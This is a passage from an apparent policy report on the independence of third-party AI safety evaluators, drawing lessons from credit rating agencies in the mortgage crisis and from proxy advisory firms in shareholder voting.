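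Lack of money does not fully explain who ran the models, since Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises either. It translated and judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi, a role much like Kenya's, and it is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted a larger one. Central control is not always a flaw, because an exercise meant to develop a common method needs someone to keep the method the same. But when ten institutes put their names to a result, it matters how many of them could have got a different one. In the language tests, a second institute could have rerun a random sample of the questions on its own system, which would have caught many set-up errors with little extra work.

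### What the AEF-1 standard asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, the private evaluators' association, sets minimum terms for an independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. Adan and colleagues describe four main conditions:

- The evaluator can at least put any question it likes to the model, and ideally can examine the model's internal workings.
- It has enough time for thorough work and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
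- It decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- It is open about its methods.

METR's Mythos 5.1 evaluation did well on the first condition, since METR could also read the model's reasoning. It is less clear that it met the third, control over how to present results, because Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the result. The veto over the October review is even harder to reconcile with that condition. METR explained the developer's rights each time, which is useful, but the restrictions still applied.

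Adan and colleagues checked eight African evaluations that had an African evaluator against the standard, and none documented all the minimum conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two that came closest, one from Uganda and one from South Africa, were limited by a lack of money rather than by dependence on a provider. A strict standard could therefore favour the few evaluators that already have funding and good relations with developers, and shrink the field further.

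AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so three evaluators could each satisfy it and still use the same flawed test. And it assumes the evaluator already has access, so it doesn't help one that a developer has turned away, or one that met every condition for this model but isn't invited to test the next. Adan and colleagues want developers to offer renewable access lasting several years, including access to a model's internal workings where the evaluation needs it. If the developer could not end the arrangement early, an evaluator could publish a harsh finding in the first year and still test models in the second.

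## Credit rating agencies and the mortgage securities of the 2000s

AI evaluators are only a few years old, so there is little data on how money or access affects what they report. Credit rating agencies have judged borrowers for more than a century, and economists can compare their ratings with what the borrowers later repaid.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default, or miss a payment it owes, and on how much lenders would get back if it did. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA to D, and Moody's uses slightly different letters. A rating of BBB or better counts as investment grade. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out that the scale lets investors who know little about a company compare tens of thousands of securities quickly.

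### How issuers came to pay and investors came to need ratings

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. One explanation, which Becker and Milbourn repeat, is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on. By 2008, S&P charged corporate issuers at least $67,500 and usually up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or about $212,000 for a $500 million bond.

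Regulators gave investors another reason to want ratings. In 1936, they barred American banks from holding bonds below investment grade, and Moreau (2007) describes a second wave of such rules in the 1970s. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their securities. It accepted ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which it called nationally recognised statistical rating organisations. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the SEC never defined this term or explained how another agency could qualify, and had recognised only four more agencies by 2000.

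Insurers still work under rules of this kind. An American insurer must set aside about $1.5 million for a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+ or BB, just below investment grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The requirement depends on the rating, whatever the insurer thinks of the bond, so a high rating saves the insurer money even if the insurer doesn't believe it.

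The three agencies of 1975 still dominate. The table uses figures for the end of 2023 from the SEC (2025).

| Agency | Share of all ratings | Share excluding government bonds | Share of asset-backed securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Seven others | 5.8% | 21.4% | 32.8% |

The three agencies had 98.8% of all ratings in 2007 and 94.2% in 2023. Government bonds make up three-quarters of the total, so these figures understate how much smaller agencies have gained in other markets. In mortgage securities, for example, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated more than any other agency in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026).

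### How pools of risky loans became AAA bonds

In the 2000s, banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold bonds that paid out of the homeowners' repayments. They divided these residential mortgage-backed securities into layers called tranches. If some homeowners defaulted, the lowest tranche lost money first, and the top tranche lost nothing until the losses had used up every tranche below it. The top tranche could therefore get a AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. Banks then pooled tranches, often the lower ones, from many mortgage securities and divided the new pool in the same way to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Most of a CDO could again be rated AAA.

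All this depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security pools loans from ten regions, each with a 10% chance of a housing slump, and that the top tranche, rated AAA, loses money only if at least five regions slump. If the regions are independent, this happens 0.16% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall nationally, and that each region's chance of a slump is 55% if they do and 5% if they don't. Each region still has a 10% chance overall, but the top tranche now loses money 7.4% of the time, about 45 times as often. An agency that estimated every region's risk correctly could therefore still badly underestimate the tranche's risk if it assumed the regions were independent.

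The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis of 2008, found roughly this mistake in the CDO models. They were built on the assumption that successful loans in one region would offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever in the country risky loans were common. Thousands of ratings depended on the same assumption, so they all failed together.

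Nobody involved in making the securities had much reason to slow down. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that higher volume brought bankers more fees, which led to bonuses. The rating agencies also earned a fee for each deal they rated. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn think the industry's growth came mostly from structured products, which include CDOs. According to the commission, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

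HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes figures from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's hearing in June 2010. Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 42,625 mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007. It did so 9,029 times in 2006, or more than 30 times each working day. At the time of the hearing, only four American companies had the same rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Many of the securities suffered losses, though a downgrade doesn't by itself mean that investors lost money.

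The downgrades came in bursts. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, describes how Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch for a downgrade more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Because these securities were no longer investment grade, rules meant to keep investors out of risky bonds made many investors sell at the same time, after prices had already fallen.

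### Shopping for a rating

Ratings shopping can make published ratings too high even if every agency is honest, because an issuer that gets several ratings and publishes only the most favourable one benefits from luck. AI developers benefited in the same way when they tested many private variants on Arena and published only the best result.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) added the complexity of the security to this argument. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so shopping gains the issuer little. They disagree more about a complicated one, so an issuer that shops around is more likely to find a rating that happens to be too high. The model therefore predicts that ratings become more biased as securities become more complex, as they did in the 2000s.

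In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), agencies can also inflate ratings on purpose. In simplified form, an agency gains by inflating when

f > pV,

where f is the extra fee it earns, p is the chance that investors find out, and V is the future profit it would then lose. With an extra fee of $1 million, a 5% chance of discovery and $30 million of future profit at stake, the agency does better by being honest, because it would lose $1.5 million on average. If new rivals halve its future profit, the expected loss falls to $750,000 and inflation pays. Becker and Milbourn summarise two further predictions of the full model: agencies inflate more when more investors take ratings on trust, and competition makes the problem worse.

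The theory fits CDOs better than ordinary corporate bonds. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't block a harsh rating by refusing to pay for it. The agencies can rate these bonds without the issuer's help because companies that issue public bonds also publish detailed accounts. The issuer of a CDO could prevent an unwelcome rating by keeping the details of the loans to itself.

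### Adjustments beyond the model

In the agencies' defence, Witt (2010), a former Moody's manager, told the commission that almost every major participant in the markets had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble, and that critics had made scapegoats of the agencies. S&P said it regretted not foreseeing the speed and extent of the downturn (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*). But the commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

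An honest mistake about house prices would explain a faulty model, but not why an agency gave higher ratings than its own model supported. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the size of the AAA tranche that a top agency approved with the size its main model implied. In the working-paper version, they reported that the approved tranche was 12.1% larger on average, so where the model supported $500 million of AAA bonds, the agency would typically have approved about $560 million.

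Griffin and Tang found that the model's unadjusted output would have been more accurate than the ratings after analysts' adjustments. These adjustments were largest where the model had supported the least AAA, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Judgement can still improve on a model, since analysts may know things that the model leaves out.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) found another sign of leniency inside a single agency. They compared the division that rated new CDOs with the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs. Both departments worked for the same company and had the same reputation to protect, so a general failure to foresee the crash does not easily explain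 the gap.

A second agency's rating gave investors less protection than they thought. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that investors paid extra for AAA tranches rated by both S&P and Moody's, yet these tranches defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The agencies often disagreed about how likely defaults were to occur together, and even about the quality of the assets, but they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each tended to adjust its result upwards when its rival had made more lenient assumptions. The published ratings did not show these disagreements, so an investor who relied on them alone would have mistaken a rating that one agency had raised to match the other's for independent confirmation.

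### Does it matter who pays?

S&P began charging issuers later than Moody's did, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

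The rise in ratings averaged about a fifth of a category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer some $51,000 a year in 1974 money. It occurred only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that payment by issuers raises ratings, though the effect was far smaller than the errors in the ratings of mortgage securities thirty years later.

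Higher ratings are not always worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began to charge issuers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's non-public information only when the company pays for the rating, which may explain the improvement. Payment by issuers could therefore have made agencies better informed but also slightly too generous.

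An agency that investors pay might push other agencies to rate more accurately. Xia (2014) studied S&P's ratings of individual companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the companies' credit risk, and changes in those ratings gave investors more information. Xia attributed this to S&P's concern for its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with a rival's. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so the timing was not random, but the result suggests that a small independent grader can improve a large one without replacing it.

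### When a third agency made ratings worse

Politicians often want more competition between rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew unevenly, rising from an average of 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport by air, water, truck and pipeline. This allowed Becker and Milbourn to test whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch gained the most.

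As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from S&P and Moody's moved closer to AAA and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated above it where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

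Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the pattern didn't arise because companies there had become harder to judge. Shopping can't easily explain it either, because individual bonds with a Fitch rating tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced V in the formula above, the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation.

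The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market with stricter controls for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. Results from other markets are mixed. A study that Becker and Milbourn cite found that insurance company ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did.

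Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, had reached a similar view to Becker and Milbourn's, suggesting in a 2007 memorandum that competition could penalise quality. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a passage saying that quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. McDaniel was right that investors who already own a bond lose money when its rating falls, though as head of one of the three largest agencies he had an obvious interest in arguing against competition.

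Reputation seems to restrain the agencies when they have profits to protect and investors can see their mistakes. Becker and Milbourn cite earlier work on Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Their own results also suggest that corporate ratings contained much useful information where Fitch had a small market share. Mortgage CDOs, by contrast, were new, complicated and hard for outsiders to check, so an inaccurate rating could bring in fees for years before it damaged the agency's reputation.

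### Reforms and the board that never assigned a rating

A 2006 law had already given the SEC power to register and examine rating agencies, and required the agencies to disclose conflicts of interest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. This could weaken the artificial demand for high ratings, but it didn't bind everyone who relied on ratings. State insurance regulators still use them to set capital requirements. Open Banker reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only the three largest agencies in several of its investment programmes.

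An amendment that the Senate passed in 2010 would have stopped issuers from choosing who rated their structured products. A board would have assigned an agency to each new security. The issuer would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won work by being lenient. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a request for comments in May 2011 and a report to Congress in December 2012, but the SEC never set up the board. Economists have since tested random assignment with pollution auditors, so the evidence for the idea is better now than it was then.

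Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that stopping issuers from choosing and paying agencies would not by itself make ratings accurate. If a board assigned the work instead, agencies would lose one reason to be lenient, but an agency with guaranteed work may have little reason to do it well. The board would also need to measure accuracy and give less work to agencies that performed badly.

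The European Union has instead encouraged the use of smaller agencies. According to Regulation Tomorrow, an issuer planning to use two or more agencies must consider one with less than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't appoint one. If Becker and Milbourn are right, this could make ratings worse, because the issuer still chooses the agency and the smaller agency needs to attract issuers.

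Conflicts of interest have persisted despite all these reforms. SEC examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods (Carrier Management, 2013). SEC staff reported in January 2025 that a senior employee at one agency had taken part in both selling and deciding ratings. At another, an analyst had sat on committees that rated a company whose securities the analyst owned. Investors would probably not have known about either case without examinations.

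### Private ratings and insurers that want high grades

The latest worry is private credit, loans that investment firms make or arrange outside the public bond market. Many of these loans have private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to the party that pays and to others entitled to see them. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) counted 8,229 of these ratings among the securities that American insurance regulators reviewed in 2024, or 42% of the total, up from 25% a year earlier. Small and medium-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used.

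Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, studied private ratings that investors themselves had paid for. Investors normally want accurate ratings, but insurers also want high ones, because these reduce the capital they have to hold. When regulators proposed a reform in 2017 that would raise capital requirements more for some insurers than for others, the insurers facing the largest increases expanded their use of private ratings most. This is hard to explain if they only wanted to keep information confidential, since the less affected insurers had the same reason to do that.

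Bonds with private ratings defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were inflated by one notch overall, and by three notches for investment-grade bonds. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB-. They also warn against judging rating inflation from interest rates. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated ones, but part of that compensated investors for holding bonds that were harder to sell.

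Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar result in June 2026. The Royal Gazette reports that they found privately rated assets about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, though the loss rate was still below 1%. They estimated that accurate ratings would require life insurers to hold $4.5 billion more capital. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS called the conclusions "severely flawed", partly because the study didn't distinguish between agencies. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) of KBRA reviewed the study's methods and interpretation of the evidence in a reply headed "Much Ado About Nothing". Many insurers would share the extra $4.5 billion, so the figure doesn't show that any of them is close to failing. But some insurers rely on private ratings much more than others, and the loss rates come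 from fairly calm years.

Regulators have had trouble responding. Their national association once compared its own ratings of 109 securities with later private ratings and found the private ones three notches higher on average, but it withdrew the report after the industry objected. In 2024 it gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they thought unreasonable, starting in January 2026, but KBRA (2026) says this has been delayed. The SEC has acted against one agency, Egan-Jones, whose coverage seems to have improved S&P's ratings. In August 2026 the SEC declined Egan-Jones's application to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, as Egan-Jones (2026) acknowledged. Five months earlier, Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) had reported that the SEC doubted whether the agency had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings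 with integrity".

### What carries over to AI graders

The insurers' case matters for proposals to have the users of AI grades pay for them. A company that buys an AI model to run its own systems wants to know if the model is unsafe, but one that needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator or its own insurer may want the cheapest pass available and would have little reason to complain about a lenient grader. The same could happen if a law reduced the obligations of developers with good grades.

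Grading an AI model before release is more like rating a CDO than a corporate bond, because the developer controls the information and can refuse access to a grader it expects to be harsh. Public scorecards are more like S&P's unsolicited bond ratings. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI even though xAI didn't answer its survey, so xAI could not avoid an F by staying silent. But bond analysts work from audited accounts in a standard format, while scorecard publishers have only what each company chooses to disclose. Scorecards are therefore better at preventing developers from shopping for a lenient grader than at replacing an evaluator with access to the model.

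The effect of competition also seems to depend on who chooses the evaluator. A new evaluator that developers could hire instead of a strict one might lower standards, as Fitch may have done. One that developers neither choose nor pay could raise them, as Egan-Jones did at S&P. Most current evaluators earn little from any one developer, so the findings about fees apply more to the commercial auditors that new laws may bring in than to METR, which charged nothing for its test of Mythos 5.1.

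The biggest difference between credit ratings and AI safety grades is how they can be checked against outcomes. Enough companies default for Becker and Milbourn to compare ratings with outcomes after only three years. They still describe the feedback as slow, since many bonds have ten or twenty years to run when first rated, and it is slowest for AAA bonds, which should almost never default.

A grade for catastrophic risk has this problem in an extreme form. Suppose a panel says that each of nine AI companies has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, when the true figure is 1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe would still be about 40%, compared with 91% if the panel were right. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the panel was right, and people might not discover its error until a catastrophe happened.

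AI graders could make smaller predictions that can be checked sooner, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within six months. Readers could then compare graders' records, as they can with stock analysts who forecast next year's earnings. This would expose careless graders, but it would be less useful for showing how well graders judge dangers that no model has yet posed. Investors trusted Moody's and S&P to rate CDOs partly because the agencies already had decades of experience with corporate bonds.

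## Proxy advisers and the shareholders who follow them

A fund can lose money on a bond if it trusts a bad credit rating, but it may never notice that it has followed bad voting advice. Its own votes rarely decide the outcome, and it bears only a small share of the cost when shareholders choose badly.

Shareholders of American public companies vote each year on board members and executive pay, and occasionally on mergers. Most vote by proxy, meaning they send in their votes instead of attending the meeting. A proxy adviser researches the proposals and recommends how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of this market, according to the Justice Department.

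### Why funds buy voting advice

*Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013, a draft of a paper published in 2015) studied 2,008 American companies. The median holding of an institutional investor was 0.03% of a company, and the median company was worth about $1.2 billion. If a better decision raised that company's value by 1% (an invented figure), the investor would gain about $3,500, and the gain would be due to its own vote only if that vote had decided the outcome. By 2011 the average company put more than nine items on its ballot, so a fund with shares in 2,000 companies had about 19,000 decisions to make each year, hardly any of which would repay the cost of research.

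Regulators wanted funds to vote anyway. Brian Daly directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) division that oversees investment managers. His speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traced current practice to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor, which treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of a manager's duty to the plan's members. The SEC adopted a similar rule in 2003. Its staff also indicated, in letters they have since withdrawn, that managers could avoid a conflict of interest by handing the decision to a proxy adviser. Daly acknowledged that the SEC may have led managers to treat advisers as a legal safe harbour, even for routine votes. Regulators therefore helped to create the demand for voting advice, as they had for credit ratings.

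An adviser can research a proposal once and sell the result to hundreds of funds. ISS covers almost 40,000 meetings in 115 countries for more than 1,600 institutional clients. A newcomer would have to cover thousands of meetings before a large fund could switch to it, which helps explain why so few have succeeded. Egan-Jones, the small firm whose credit ratings seem to have improved S&P's, was among those that failed to win a meaningful share of the market.

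### Voting on autopilot

A fund can set its votes to follow the adviser's recommendations automatically unless someone intervenes, a practice critics call robo-voting. Iliev and Lowry (2015), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that more than 25% of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. Funds relied on it less when they had more to gain from research or could do it more cheaply. These more independent funds also earned higher risk-adjusted returns. Their research may have helped, but skilled managers might be better at both investing and voting.

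Glass Lewis doesn't publish its recommendations, so Larcker and colleagues inferred them from four fund managers that disclosed following its policies on pay: Charles Schwab, Neuberger Berman, Loomis Sayles and Invesco. Across about 1,850 companies, the four disagreed in only six cases, so they were effectively expressing a single opinion, that of Glass Lewis.

The advisers themselves disagreed much more. ISS opposed 13% of the pay plans and Glass Lewis 21%. They made the same recommendation 79% of the time, but mainly because both approved most plans. Both objected in only 22.5% of the cases where at least one did, or about 115 companies. If they had decided independently, both would have objected at roughly 50. Much of the uniformity therefore came from the funds that followed one or the other.

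### How many votes ISS moves

Pay plans that ISS opposed in 2011 won 69% of the vote on average, and the others won 93%. ISS has argued that such gaps don't prove influence, because investors who share its principles would object to the same plans without its advice.

Malenko and Shen (2018) described to the SEC how they had tested this in a 2016 study. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry median. Companies just above and just below that cutoff should be similar, since small movements in share prices decide which side they fall on. Yet the chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% just above the cutoff to 25% just below it.

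So about 15 in every 100 companies near the cutoff got a negative recommendation only because they had fallen below it. Any sudden drop in shareholder support at the cutoff must come from those 15, so dividing the drop by 0.15 gives the effect of a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen put that effect at 25 percentage points, which implies an average drop of just under four points. Companies on either side of the cutoff had similar pay plans, and the drop disappeared in 2012, when ISS stopped using the rule. Both findings suggest that ISS's recommendation caused the difference in votes.

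The method covers only pay votes near the cutoff in those two years, although simple comparisons of other companies and later years gave similar figures. Influence may be weaker elsewhere. Gosling, in *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance*, reports an estimate of 10 to 15 points for British pay votes between 2015 and 2017. The estimate compares how the same institutions voted when they were among a company's ten largest investors with how they voted when they were not.

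Malenko and Shen also noticed that a simple comparison of votes gave almost the same estimate of ISS's influence as their more careful method. If ISS and the large investors who do their own research had been spotting the same faults, the simple comparison should have given a higher estimate. One explanation is that ISS applied general rules while the large investors studied the particular company. In that case, the two groups had different information, and each investor who stopped doing research to follow ISS took some of that information out of the vote.

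A 25-point loss of support seldom defeats a pay plan, and the vote doesn't bind the board. Only 32 of the companies that Larcker and colleagues studied failed to win a majority, and ISS had supported none of them. Even so, boards tend to change their pay practices once more than 20% of shareholders object.

### Boards that write pay plans for the adviser

Boards can often guess what an adviser will object to, because ISS publishes much of its policy. In the eight months before sending out their 2011 voting documents, 275 of the 2,008 companies announced pay changes that clearly fitted the advisers' policies, such as tying share awards to performance or rewriting the payments executives would receive after a takeover. Companies were more likely to make such changes if they would otherwise have failed a version of ISS's main pay test, and if more of their investors tended to follow ISS. In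 a survey, more than 70% of directors and executives said proxy advisers had influenced their pay plans.

On 2 March 2011, Disney's board urged shareholders to disregard ISS's objection to its pay plan. On 18 March it removed the main feature ISS disliked, without explaining why, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day. General Electric also changed its chief executive's stock options after what it called constructive conversations with shareholders.

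Larcker and colleagues tested whether such changes helped shareholders by looking at share prices on the day each company filed its announcement. After adjusting for market movements, they found that each change that suited the advisers was associated with a return 0.44 percentage points lower than for other pay changes, a loss of about $5 million for the median company. They concluded that the advisers' policies had led boards to replace pay plans with ones that suited their companies less well.

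The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that boards changed their plans. Similar changes between 2006 and 2010 had no clear effect on share prices, so the new features were not obviously harmful in themselves. Investors might have taken an announcement just before the first compulsory pay vote as a sign that the board expected trouble. Among twelve companies that changed or promised to change their plans after publishing their voting documents, the average fall in share price was too small to distinguish from chance.

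A law school that gives temporary jobs to its own graduates changes little except its score, but these boards changed what their executives earned and when. A grader looking for box-ticking could therefore have mistaken the changes for success. The problem was that ISS applied similar standards to companies with very different needs.

### When good advice makes votes worse

*Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) uses a model to show that an adviser can make shareholders' decisions worse even if its advice is unbiased and more accurate than any investor's own research. Each investor can pay for research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both or do neither. They then vote, by majority, on a proposal that is equally likely to help or harm the company.

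In the simplest version, one investor is choosing between research and advice at the same price, and the other investors either follow the adviser or know nothing. The investor's vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and such a split gives no evidence about whether the adviser is right. Malenko and Malenko explained in a 2016 draft that the investor should therefore buy the more accurate source, even if the difference is tiny and many others already follow the adviser.

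Following a proxy adviser is sensible for each investor but can be bad for all of them. Investors who do their own research make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a vote, while those who follow the same adviser all make the same mistake. As with graders who adopt a shared test, the majority can be wrong more often even though each investor has become more accurate. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, or copying earlier voters as in a cascade.

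A very accurate adviser may earn more by charging a high fee and selling to only some investors, which leaves the rest uninformed. A less accurate adviser does more damage if its fee falls, because more investors buy its advice instead of doing their own research. Reducing an adviser's market power could therefore improve decisions or harm them, depending on how accurate its advice is.

All this assumes that investors would do research if they had no adviser. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* tested this. Advisers' influence had no effect on a company's value when large shareholders had their own reasons to do research, but could increase it when ownership was dispersed among many small holders. The results are consistent with the idea that shareholders use advice in place of their own research, but they offer little support for the claim that proxy advisers leave shareholders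 worse off overall.

An adviser that earns its money from readers also has a reason to bias its public recommendations. Few investors will pay for research on a proposal that is almost certain to pass. Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2025) showed in a model that an adviser can raise demand for its research by biasing its recommendations against the likelier outcome, which makes the vote closer and each investor's decision more important. The adviser still gains by keeping the reports it sells unbiased and precise. An AI grader that gave away its grades and sold the analysis behind them would have a similar reason to make the grades surprising.

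### Selling to both sides

ISS and Glass Lewis also sell consulting to companies whose pay plans and directors they judge. Carter and Carlock explain in *President Trump’s Executive Order on Proxy Advisors* that the consultants help companies model the private tests behind the recommendations. Investors pay for the recommendations and companies pay for help in getting good ones, whereas in credit ratings the issuer pays for the grade itself.

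ISS runs the consulting through a separate subsidiary, with a firewall between its staff and the analysts who write the recommendations. If the firewall works, an analyst can't reward a company for being a client, but it doesn't change the incentives of the firm that owns both businesses. Companies will pay more for help with a test if the test is influential and hard to predict, so ISS has a financial reason to keep some of its methods private. Carter and Carlock think publishing the models could leave the consulting businesses without work. They also warn that closing those businesses without publishing the models would leave companies knowing even less about how advisers judge them.

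*Outsourcing Corporate Governance* offers some evidence that the conflict affected recommendations. When Glass Lewis began to cover a company, an established adviser that served both companies and investors became less favourable to management on most types of proposal. Egan-Jones had a similar effect on S&P. Glass Lewis now has a consulting business of its own, so it may be a weaker check than it was.

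Further competition might not remove bias. *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice* models advisers competing for clients with different values. In the model, competition lowers prices and drives out careless advisers, but the remaining advisers move away from the centre and slant their advice in different directions. Their errors would then be less alike, but the votes might not better represent what investors want.

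### Clients who set their own rules

The advisers reply that clients decide how to vote, and many give the adviser their own policy to apply. A fund might, for example, tell it to oppose any director who sits on more than four boards. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used data from a major adviser and found that 80% of funds received customised recommendations, which differed substantially from the standard ones. A fund that automatically follows customised recommendations may still be carrying out a decision that its own staff made earlier.

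The fund industry makes a similar argument. Paul Schott Stevens, responding to claims that funds vote as a block, reported that funds supported 25.7% of shareholder proposals on social and environmental matters in 2017, while ISS supported 56.5%. These figures rule out universal robo-voting, but they are consistent with the amount that Iliev and Lowry found. If a quarter of the funds had followed ISS on every one of these votes, the others would have needed to support only about 15% of the proposals to produce the same average.

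Funds with customised voting policies can still share errors. Two funds may have different rules about executive pay, but if both rely on an analyst who has misread a company's bonus plan, both can apply their rules to the same wrong number.

The best argument for the advisers is that without them, funds short of time would mostly defer to management instead of doing more research, as Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) argue in *Other People's Votes*. Rather than do without advisers, Hu and colleagues would help funds notice the few decisions that deserve attention. Advisers would flag recommendations that involve difficult trade-offs or company-specific facts, and every client would receive the flags by default. At present, clients have to ask for such alerts, and those who ask tend to need them least. Hu and colleagues would also bar funds from relying on automatic voting alone.

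### From advisers to political targets

ISS and Glass Lewis have become political targets because they have recommended votes on climate change, diversity and other disputed subjects. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that requires advisers to disclose when non-financial factors influence their recommendations on companies incorporated there, but a court has blocked it for now. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against the advisers' influence. In *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Gerber, Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues describe the order's instructions to several agencies. The SEC is to review its rules on advisers and assess whether managers broke their duties by following advice on non-financial matters. The Federal Trade Commission is to look for unfair competition, and the Department of Labor is to tighten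 the rules for pension plans.

The advisers had begun to scale back their standard voting advice before the order. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would end its standard voting policy in 2027 and help each client apply its own. ISS introduced research without recommendations. It also no longer generally supports shareholder proposals on diversity, climate change, human rights and political contributions, and instead considers each one separately.

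In *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen describe reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo would stop using proxy advisers' recommendations. JPMorgan chose to rely instead on its own staff, with the help of an internal AI system.

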